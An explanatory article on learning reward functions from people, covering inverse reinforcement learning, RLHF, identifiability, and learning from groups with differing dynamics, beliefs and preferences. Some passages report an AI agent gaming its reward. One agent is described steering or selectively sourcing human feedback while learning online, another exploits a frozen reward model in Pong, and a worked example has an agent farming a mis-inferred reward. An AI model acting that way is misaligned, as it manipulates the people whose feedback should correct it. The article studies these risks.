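# Learning a reward function from many people, and the incentive to influence them

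## How a machine learns a reward function from people

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from evidence about people's preferences, rather than following a goal written by a programmer. The evidence can be a record of how people act, or their answers when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers have used reward learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights. It is also a common step in training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

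Most of the theory, including the vocabulary and main formulas still in use, was developed for a simple case in which an agent learns from one person with settled preferences and does not affect that person. Many real systems learn from large groups of people who disagree, and some also affect the people they learn from.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard framework is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It describes an agent that makes one choice after another. Take a woman who drives home from work every evening. The *state* is her situation at a given moment: she is at the junction, say, with the motorway on one side and a back road on the other. An *action* is something she can do there, such as joining the motorway. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action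 leads from one state to the next. For her, the motorway runs freely on 80% of evenings and jams on 20%. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how she got there.)

The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and in some versions to the next state as well. Her reward might be minus one for every minute on the road. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so with a factor of 0.9, ten points received one step from now count as nine. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward. If the motorway takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, it takes her 16 minutes on average. The back road always takes 20, so her best policy is to join the motorway.

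Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a good policy by trial and error, but writing down the reward is often harder than finding the policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might reward any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but would then have to add terms for the gaps in front and behind, and do a good deal of tuning.

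### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the states, the actions, the dynamics and a record of a person's behaviour, and searches for the reward function that best explains that behaviour. The person is called the *demonstrator*.

To explain behaviour, a method needs a theory of how rewards produce it. The usual theory is that people are more likely to take better actions but sometimes take worse ones. If the theory were that people always take the best action, a single evening on the back road would refute the idea that our driver cares only about minutes. Under the usual theory, the probability of an action in a one-off choice is proportional to exp(β × value of the action), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The motorway is worth 4 minutes more than the back road, so the driver takes it on 73% of evenings if β is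 0.25, 98% if β is 1, and 50% if β is 0.

There are two common ways to extend this to sequences of choices. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, but values each action as though every later choice would be perfect. A *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator maximises the total reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the value of an action allows for random choices later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the entropy model the most popular form of IRL. It is practical for learning from people because it gives no record of behaviour a probability of zero.

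An algorithm fits such a model by adjusting it repeatedly. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes, tolls and scenery. In each round, the algorithm computes the softened policy for the current weights and adds up how much of each feature that policy collects. It then raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator collects more of and lowers the weight of any feature the demonstrator collects less of. The final policy is the most random of all the policies that match the demonstrator's totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which concerns very large populations of interacting agents, still uses this principle to choose among explanations that fit equally well.

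### Asking for comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. It is easier to show someone two results and ask which is better.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works for complicated behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a second network learned to act in ways that scored well on those predictions. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did when trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, a one-legged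 simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no ready-made reward function.

The predictor in such a system is a *reward model*. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score r and makes the chance of preferring one option to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Chess ratings work similarly, since a gap in Elo points predicts how often the stronger player wins. In a language model, the score comes from a small extra output layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number.

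Suppose that a reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If she picks A, the loss is 0.31. If she picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. If the scores could move independently, one training step of size 1 after she picks B would lower A's score to 0.77 and raise B's to 1.23, and the predicted probability of A would fall to 0.39. In a neural network the scores share parameters, so the step also shifts the scores of other replies. Over many comparisons, the loss is smallest when the predicted shares match the observed ones. If 73 out of 100 answers favour A, the best-fitting difference in scores is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

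Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes no matter how obvious the right choice is. The predicted preference therefore never rises above 95%.

### Why the evidence never fixes the reward completely

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a key issue, degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same observed policy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Softened rationality rules out this reward, because a driver with nothing at stake would split her evenings evenly between the roads, but other ambiguities remain.

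The driver's choices don't determine the scale of her reward function. Suppose she takes the motorway on 73% of evenings, and β measures how consistently she chooses the better option. Her choices then determine only the product of β and the difference in value between her options. A difference of 4 minutes would fit them as well as a difference of 2 minutes with β twice as large.

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, provided that every course of action lasts equally long or goes on forever, because all the totals then rise together. If an action can end the task early, the constant does matter. For example, a large enough bonus per minute on the road would make the slowest route the best one. In a Bradley-Terry model the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People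 judging chatbots compare answers to the same question, so one can add a separate constant for each question without changing any predicted preference, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether the best answer to one question is better than the best answer to another.

Reward can also be moved between the present and the future without changing the best behaviour. If the motorway trip is split into two steps, joining and driving, we can add 9 points to the driver's reward for joining and subtract 10 from her reward on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth exactly 9 points when she joins, so the two changes cancel and she drives as before. From her behaviour alone, nobody could tell whether she enjoys the slip road and dislikes the motorway or feels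 nothing about either. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that changes of this sort, together with multiplying the reward by a positive number, preserve the best policy in every environment, and that any other change can spoil it in some environment. For softened demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact formula for the rewards that remain possible, and evidence from suitably different environments can narrow them down.

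Often none of this matters. If all the rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same policy, any of them will do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned that observation into a general test, and most of the sources of evidence they studied pass it when the agent will act in the environment where the evidence arose. Trouble starts when the dynamics change. Our driver's choices reveal what the motorway is worth to her on average, at a 20% chance of a jam. They do not reveal how that average divides between clear evenings and jammed ones. Here are three rewards that explain her behaviour equally well, and what each implies if roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 60%:

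| Reward when clear | Reward when jammed | Average at 20% jams | Average at 60% jams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −40 | −16 | −28 |
| −16 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| 0 | −80 | −16 | −48 |

The back road is worth −20 throughout. After the roadworks, the motorway is the better route under the middle row, and the back road is better under the other two. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that if rewards may depend on how an action turns out, then wherever the dynamics differ, the old evidence puts no limit on the average reward of an action.

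Comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than demonstrations can, because people make errors. If they err more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of their errors shows how far apart the options are, whereas error-free comparisons show only their order. In theory, unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result assumes that people's errors follow an exact pattern. Skalse and colleagues think that assumption is unlikely to hold perfectly in practice.

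### Learning first, or learning while acting

In two-stage learning, researchers collect the evidence, fit the reward, freeze it, and only then train an agent to maximise it. In online learning, the agent acts while the reward is still changing, and its behaviour supplies new evidence. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF in the same way. The offline form uses only preferences gathered beforehand, while the online form keeps gathering them during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains that in the offline form, a fixed model writes all the answers that people judge, so the fitted reward has no effect on them. In the online form, a model trained on all the earlier rounds writes the answers in each round, so each fit shapes the evidence for the next.

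A good reason to learn online is that a frozen reward model is reliable only for the kind of behaviour that people judged, and an agent in training soon behaves differently. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, for instance, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training.

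An agent that optimises its reward function while still learning it can affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this makes a person's feedback a target of optimisation. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts whatever answer comes back. The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and reward is easier to get in banking than in medicine. A child who knows this can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. An agent with a frozen reward model can still exploit mistakes in the model, but it can't change it.

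Repeated data collection does not by itself give an agent a reason to steer the learning process. In the online scheme that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses, each round's model is optimised for the reward fitted so far, and its objective does not include the effect on later fits. Armstrong's child does take that effect into account. Some commercial products now get feedback quickly from the people the model serves. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Its coding agent, Composer, receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By Cursor's account, most other providers use static datasets or paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

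### When the evidence comes from many people

Arora and Doshi describe recordings of motorway merging that come from many cars but are used to learn the preferences of "a typical driver". Pooled data like this may not show whether the people share the same preferences. Suppose a record of 100 evenings contains 73 motorway trips. It might come from one driver who sometimes chooses differently, or from 73 people who always take the motorway and 27 who never do. Those 27 might dislike motorways, or they might care only about travel time and live where jams are more frequent. At a 60% chance of a jam, the motorway takes 28 minutes on average, so the back road is the sensible choice for them. Comparisons are ambiguous in the same way, since a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 fits a single hesitant judge and a crowd split 73 to 27 equally well. In a crowd, the fitted scores can behave less like any one person's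 preferences than like the result of a Borda count, a vote in which an option's score is its average share of support against each of the others.

The other question is what an agent can gain by influencing the people it learns from. Reinforcement learning treats the reward function as fixed, but Lambert observes that human preferences drift all the time, even while people are judging a long series of examples. An agent that learns online from many people may be able to push that drift in a direction that benefits it, or to collect more feedback from the people whose wishes are easiest to satisfy.

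## What follows when all demonstrators act under the same dynamics

The usual way to learn from a group rules out the possibility that the 27 drivers who avoid the motorway live where it jams more often. It assumes that all the demonstrators act under the same dynamics, so that any difference in their behaviour comes from something else, such as taste, patience or chance. This is the *shared-dynamics assumption*. (The term does not cover how people's preferences change over time.)

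The assumption makes three separate claims:

- Everyone faces the same transition probabilities. The motorway jams equally often for every driver in the record.
- Everyone believes the true probabilities. No driver thinks that the motorway jams on half of all evenings when it jams on 20%.
- The agent that uses the learned reward will act under those probabilities too.

The claim that the agent acts under the same dynamics as the demonstrators is often false, because people infer preferences in order to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the branch of economics that estimates preferences from choices over time. One of their examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the tax much. There is little data on how Danes behave when the tax is low, so economists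 inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and computed what they would do under other taxes. In other uses the claim is close to true. Researchers learned a model of travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. The resulting route recommender works on much the same roads those travellers used, and it improved route quality by 16–24%.

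A method can assume shared dynamics and still let rewards differ from person to person, for instance by treating each reward as a mixture of a few common patterns. The theory starts with the simpler case where everyone has the same reward.

### One person leaves one free number per state

For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, Cao and colleagues derived this formula for the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

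Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes it. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The discount factor is γ, and λ = 1/β measures how random the person's choices are. The last term, v(s), is the value of state s, which is everything the person expects to collect from there on, including the bonus for randomness. In short form, the formula is r = λ log π − γTv + v.

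A long enough record reveals π and T, but not v. Cao and colleagues proved that for any v, meaning any assignment of numbers to states, the formula gives exactly one reward under which the person would behave as she did and would value the states at those numbers. To prove this, they compute the person's values under that reward and show that the largest gap between those values and v is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

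Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one per state. Economists reached this conclusion before machine-learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues, and adds that it holds however rich the data are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that also covers continuous states and actions.

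A small example illustrates this freedom. A woman moves between a library and a café, choosing "stay" or "switch" at every step. She gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the café and 0 for each that begins in the library. Her discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The value of being in the café is then exactly 1 higher than the value of being in the library, and from either room she picks the action that leads to the café 71% of the time.

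Now suppose the library also charges a deposit. Switching into it costs 1.8, each step of staying there pays 0.2 in interest, and switching out pays back 2. This is another way of moving reward between the present and the future. A refund of 2 at the next step is worth 1.8 to her now, and the interest exactly covers any delay, so the deposit cancels out and she still heads for the café 71% of the time. In the formula, the deposit raises v(library) by 2. Her choices are the same under the plain reward and the deposit reward, so no record of them, however long, can distinguish the two.

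That does no harm if an agent trained on the deposit reward works in the same two rooms. But suppose it works in a building where the door opens only from the café side. If it stays in the café, it collects 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. If it enters the library and pulls at the stuck handle forever, it pays the deposit once and collects a refund of 2 at every later step, for a discounted total of 17.2. It therefore chooses the library, which is worth 1 under the woman's real reward, compared with 10 for staying in the café.

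### What a second person adds

If a second person has the same reward, dynamics, discount factor and λ, the formula gives the same policy, so the second record only adds data about that policy. Four times as many observed choices halve the sampling error in the estimate of π. Records from a thousand such people would give a very precise estimate of the 71% but still would not reveal the deposit. A person with a larger λ would act more erratically but would be just as indifferent to the deposit, because whether it cancels does not depend on λ.

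To get further, the people must differ in dynamics or in patience. Let two people share a reward but have their own transition probabilities and discount factors. The formula applies to each, and both versions equal the same r. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

(I − γ₁T₁)v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂)v₂ = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side comes from observed behaviour. The unknowns are the two people's values, 2|S| numbers in all, where |S| is the number of states. There is one equation for each pair of state and action.

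The *rank* of the matrix on the left is the number of independent constraints that the equations put on the unknowns. It is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues proved that two people's behaviour determines the reward, up to that constant, if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but it is hard to check. For three people the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

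In the two-room example the required rank is 3. If both people have a discount factor of 0.9 and a working door, the matrix is as follows. (The minus sign before the second person's half does not affect the rank, so the table omits it.)

| Equation for | v₁(library) | v₁(café) | v₂(library) | v₂(café) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stay" in the library | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "stay" in the café | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
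| "switch" in the library | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| "switch" in the café | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The second person's columns repeat the first person's, so the rank is 2 and the reward remains ambiguous.

If the second person's discount factor is 0.5, the last two columns become (0.5, 0, 1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5, −0.5, 1). The only remaining dependence is between the sum of the first two columns, which is 0.1 in every row, and the sum of the last two, which is 0.5 in every row. This dependence is the harmless constant, so the rank is 3.

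If instead both discount factors are 0.9 but the door never opens for the second person, "switch" leaves that person in place, just as "stay" does. The last two columns are then (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1), and the rank is again 3.

The deposit makes the reason visible. This table gives the chance that the second person chooses "switch" when in the library:

| Second person | Rank | Under the plain reward | Under the deposit reward |
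| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount 0.9, door works | 2 | 71% | 71% |
| Discount 0.5, door works | 3 | 62% | 79% |
| Discount 0.9, door stuck | 3 | 50% | 86% |

The behaviour of an impatient person, or of a person behind a stuck door, shows whether there is a deposit. To the impatient person, a refund of 2 at the next step is worth only 1 now, so the deposit is a bad deal and affects which room they choose. The person behind the stuck door would pull the handle for the refunds.

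The shared-dynamics assumption has a drawback even when it is true, because it rules out one of the two differences between demonstrators that could identify the reward. The remaining difference is their patience, expressed as a discount factor. Rolland and colleagues' condition then requires only that the actions have sufficiently different effects, and in the two rooms any two different discount factors are enough.

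### How fragile the result is

The rank condition is easy to meet in simulated environments. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, as required, in every one. In a grid of 100 cells, the condition held when moves went astray with probability 0.4 for one demonstrator and 0.2 for the other.

The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't show how much errors in real estimates will be magnified. Two people who are almost alike can satisfy it and still be nearly as uninformative as two who are identical. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two-room matrix still has rank 3, but solving for the values can magnify an error in the estimated log-probabilities about 130-fold. With 0.9 and 0.5, the error grows at most about threefold. Cao and colleagues warn that in practice the equations must be well conditioned, which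 means that they must not greatly magnify errors.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied people who share a goal but plan over different, unknown lengths of time, such as doctors who take patients off ventilators more or less aggressively. They proved that with the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the behaviour or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that reward may be wrong.

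In the two-room example, suppose that the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 but an observer assumes 0.9 and 0.7. One reward still fits both people perfectly, although it is wrong. Relative to staying in the library, it is −0.9 for switching to the café, 1.1 for staying in the café and 2 for leaving it, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The observer can't detect the error from the fit, because in this example every pair of unequal discount factors fits. More demonstrators help, because in Yao and colleagues' experiments with more than two, only a small set of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour.

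In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the problem in general, including wrong values for parameters such as the discount factor. They concluded that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

### What no number of people can reveal

An observer cannot learn some parts of a reward function, however many people they observe and however much those people's circumstances differ. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a variable that evolves regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose everyone gets an extra point of reward on sunny days. Nobody can make a day sunny, so the extra point doesn't change anyone's choices, however patient they are and whatever their local climate. The observer therefore cannot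 learn whether people like sunshine for its own sake.

Demonstrators cannot affect the weather, so their choices do not reveal how much they enjoy each kind of weather. An agent that cannot affect the weather either does not need to know this, but the missing information matters when the agent has powers that the demonstrators lacked. For example, office workers who can't adjust the heating do not reveal through their choices how much they enjoy each temperature, and an agent that runs the heating needs to know that.

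Rolland and colleagues therefore asked a more modest question, which was when the evidence is good enough for one particular new environment. Their answer is another rank condition, which holds when the observer would learn nothing more about the reward from watching one more demonstrator in the new environment. They tested it on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by itself. With 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. The transfer condition still held for a third environment, where productivity was far more volatile than in the two they had observed. In a grid world with wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to train an agent for any other pattern.

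Prior knowledge about the reward can also remove the ambiguity left by shared dynamics. When the researchers specified in the algorithm that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the data determined the weights exactly.

### Choosing the dynamics on purpose

If differences in dynamics provide information about the reward, it makes sense to create them. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration.

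The method first cycles through the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes how much a demonstration under each candidate dynamics would reveal about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and selects the most informative one.

The guarantee covers an agent trained on the learned reward under each of the available dynamics, and bounds its largest shortfall from the best achievable score. After the warm-up, this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of candidate dynamics, although more candidates can lengthen the warm-up. For dynamics outside the set, there may be an extra error that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal.

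In experiments with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively reached the same quality after 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did after 100. The variant that achieved this skips the warm-up, so the guarantee does not cover it. The full method matched the variant after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing mazes that nobody could solve often helped. When walls cut off every goal but left open space, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary cell was worth more than another.

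When the researchers made all the dynamics equivalent, choosing among them brought no advantage, as the theory predicts. The demonstrators were simulated, and the environments had at most 49 states. The method requires knowing λ and the features that make up the reward. It also relies on the demonstrators understanding each new set of dynamics and acting well under it.

### When the assumption is false and nobody knows it

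Differences between people help an algorithm infer their reward if it knows about them, but otherwise they can lead it to infer the wrong one. If a motorway jams on 60% of evenings and the algorithm assumes 20%, it underestimates the average motorway trip by 12 minutes. It can then explain why drivers there take the back road only by inferring that they dislike the motorway as much as 12 extra minutes of driving per trip. Similarly, if the algorithm doesn't know that someone uses a wheelchair, it may infer that they enjoy a long route because they never take the shorter one with steps.

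A mistaken belief has the same effect even when everyone's roads are identical. A driver who thinks the motorway jams on half of all evenings expects it to take 25 minutes. An algorithm that assumes she knows the true figure of 16 minutes infers a dislike of motorways worth 9 minutes. An agent that then drives for her will avoid motorways even though she does not mind them. People may also know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too complicated to think through. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) includes this possibility in its model of the demonstrator.

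Experimental evidence suggests that people act on wrong beliefs about dynamics. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers searched for the game physics under which this play would have been nearly optimal, and found a version that ran more slowly than the real game. Software then used the slower physics to infer where each player expected the craft to go, and fired the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often.

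In that study, the researchers estimated players' beliefs from tasks with known rewards, assuming that each player's beliefs stayed the same throughout. They needed several tasks because, with only one, the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain everything the player did. They tested the next step, learning an unknown reward, only on simulated people. Standard IRL failed when the simulated person had the wrong dynamics in mind, and it succeeded once the researchers supplied the estimated belief.

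### Estimating beliefs and reward together

Often no tasks have known rewards, so both the belief and the reward have to be learned from the same data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) treats three things as unknown: the reward, the real dynamics and the dynamics that the person believes in. Its experiments, however, set the believed dynamics equal to the real ones. Reddy and colleagues tried learning the belief and the reward at once, which did better than chance but much worse than their two-step method.

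Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, built a method that uses a person's ratings of a robot's behaviour to infer both her reward and her beliefs about what the robot can do. The method assumes that she has in mind how the robot should act, given her reward and beliefs, and that she gives higher scores to behaviour closer to that. It searches for the combination of reward and beliefs that best explains the scores.

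The researchers tested the joint method on a simulated robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some participants saw a wheeled robot and others a humanoid one, with 12 valid responses in each group. Before watching, participants rated the humanoid as more likely to spill, although the researchers had programmed it to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed participants knew the robot's real abilities wrongly inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The evidence is modest because the groups were small and the benchmark for what people wanted was a single question answered on a five-point scale.

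The method needs the robot's real dynamics, a list of the features people might care about, starting guesses about both rewards and beliefs, and an exact formula that turns those rewards and beliefs into a rating. Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and the rule that turns it into behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that a method must therefore either assume the rule or learn it from other data.

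Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies when how the person plans is unknown, whereas their method fixes how the person plans and learns the person's beliefs along with the reward. They concede that the answer is still not unique, and that learning beliefs as well makes the ambiguity worse. In the two rooms, someone in the library who picks "stay" and "switch" equally often may value both rooms the same, or may want to be in the café and believe that the door is stuck.

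## Telling one shared reward from several different ones

Even when an observer knows everyone's dynamics and beliefs, people in the same situation still choose differently. They may share a reward function and choose somewhat randomly. Some may be worse than others at getting what they all want. They may share a goal but have different styles, like tennis players who all want to win, though some rush the net and others wait for a mistake. Or they may want different things. Averaging is a good response to randomness, but if people want different things, it can produce behaviour that none of them wants.

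### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose that 60% of answers favour reply X over reply Y. As with the 73-to-27 crowd, a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.405 fits these answers equally well whether each person picks X 60% of the time or 60% of people always pick X and the rest always pick Y. A million more answers, each from a new person, would not separate the two explanations.

Asking each person the same question twice separates a noisy shared reward from a split in preferences. If everyone shares a reward but answers noisily, choosing X 60% of the time, a person's two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If 60% of people always choose X and the rest never do, the two answers always match. If people share a reward but differ in skill, the match rate falls in between. For example, if one person in five always recognises that X is better and the rest guess, X still gets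 60% of the answers, and the two answers match 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Answers favouring X | Same answer twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared reward, everyone equally noisy | 60% | 52% |
| One shared reward, a fifth are expert and the rest guess | 60% | 60% |
| 60% always prefer X, 40% always prefer Y | 60% | 100% |

If each person has their own probability of picking X, the rate at which people repeat their answer is 0.52 plus twice the variance of those probabilities across people. The excess over 52% therefore measures how much people differ. The test needs few people. If everyone were equally noisy, ten people would all repeat their answers only about once in 700 tries. The second question should come late enough that people don't just remember their first answer.

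Asking people the same question again cannot distinguish a different goal from a consistent mistake. If 40% of people want the more accurate reply but share a misconception that makes Y look accurate, they will pick Y every time. Personal style also gives stable answers. Repeating questions helps only if we know which answers came from the same person. Without that information, a method has to work from the pooled answers, as distributional preference learning does when it predicts a spread of scores for each reply.

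### Small deviations from a shared reward

Stable disagreement can be compatible with a shared reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, and that each demonstrator's weights equal a shared set of weights plus a personal deviation drawn independently from one distribution. Each demonstrator acts perfectly by her own weights, so she would give the same answer twice. They aim to find behaviour that is good by the shared weights.

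The researchers support the assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes because of distraction or limited memory, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly.

Their main result is that a method that matches the demonstrators' average feature totals, as maximum entropy IRL does, earns almost as much reward under the shared weights as picking one demonstrator at random and copying her throughout. This is because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so two policies with the same feature totals have the same reward. The guarantee can take many demonstrators. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and total rewards of up to about 17, their formula requires roughly 80,000, each observed for 38 steps, to come within 1 point with 95% confidence.

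A policy that copies an average demonstrator usually does worse than the best policy, and adding more people does not close the gap. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. They constructed a choice for which two different sets of shared weights produce exactly the same distribution of behaviour but make different options best, so even unlimited data would not show which set is true.

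In easier cases it is possible to do better than the average. Suppose three restaurants score (1, 1), (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2) for food and speed. The shared weights are 1 for food and 1 for speed, so the balanced restaurant is worth 2 and the others 1.5. If each diner's weights deviate from the shared ones by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, only about 22% of diners weight food and speed evenly enough to choose the balanced restaurant, while 39% choose each of the others.

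A vote would pick one of the specialists. The researchers' algorithm instead searches for the shared weights that would produce the observed shares, here 22%, 39% and 39%. In simulations with 500 demonstrators, it found the best option every time across a range of settings where the most popular option was wrong. The method covers only one-off choices and assumes the deviations are normally distributed.

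One person with an entirely different goal does little damage in a large group, since she contributes only one record to the average. But if the population's goals are split 60 to 40 in favour of X, matching the average gives a policy that picks X 60% of the time. This policy still performs like a randomly chosen demonstrator, although there is no shared reward to judge it by. Noothigattu and colleagues also warn that learning from a group may lead to undesirable behaviour if the group's values do not centre on a reasonable moral system.

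### Learning from people who are bad at the task

When people share a goal but differ in skill, researchers commonly give each person her own β and fit one reward to the pooled record. The less reliable people then count for less, but enough of them can still outweigh a good demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, using a choice between two options, X and Y.

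As a numerical example of their construction, suppose the rewards of X and Y add up to 1. One careful person picks X 95% of the time, and 20 careless people always pick Y. If β is 10 for the careful person and 1 for the others, the pooled fit gives Y a reward 0.25 higher than X's.

Their alternative starts from an upper limit on each person's *shortfall*, the difference between the reward she collects and the most she could have collected. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every person's shortfall is within her limit. In the example, suppose the careful person's shortfall is at most 0.05, while the careless people's could be as large as 1. The limit of 1 excludes no reward functions, however many careless people there are. The careful person's limit means that Y can be better by at most about 0.05.

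A demonstrator known to perform poorly can still help, because a limit on her losses also limits the value of whatever she fails to do. Suppose a city has two shortcuts that each save 5 minutes. One driver knows only the first and another knows only the second. An observer does not know how much time the shortcuts save, but knows that neither driver loses more than 5 minutes compared with the best route. The observer can infer that the second shortcut saves at most 5 minutes, since otherwise the first driver would lose more than that by missing it. The second driver's limit implies the same about the first shortcut.

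Suppose the observer fixes the scale of the reward by requiring the two savings to add up to 10 minutes. (Kim and colleagues similarly require all the rewards to add up to 1.) Then each shortcut must save exactly 5 minutes. The observer now knows that the best route uses both, although nobody has driven it.

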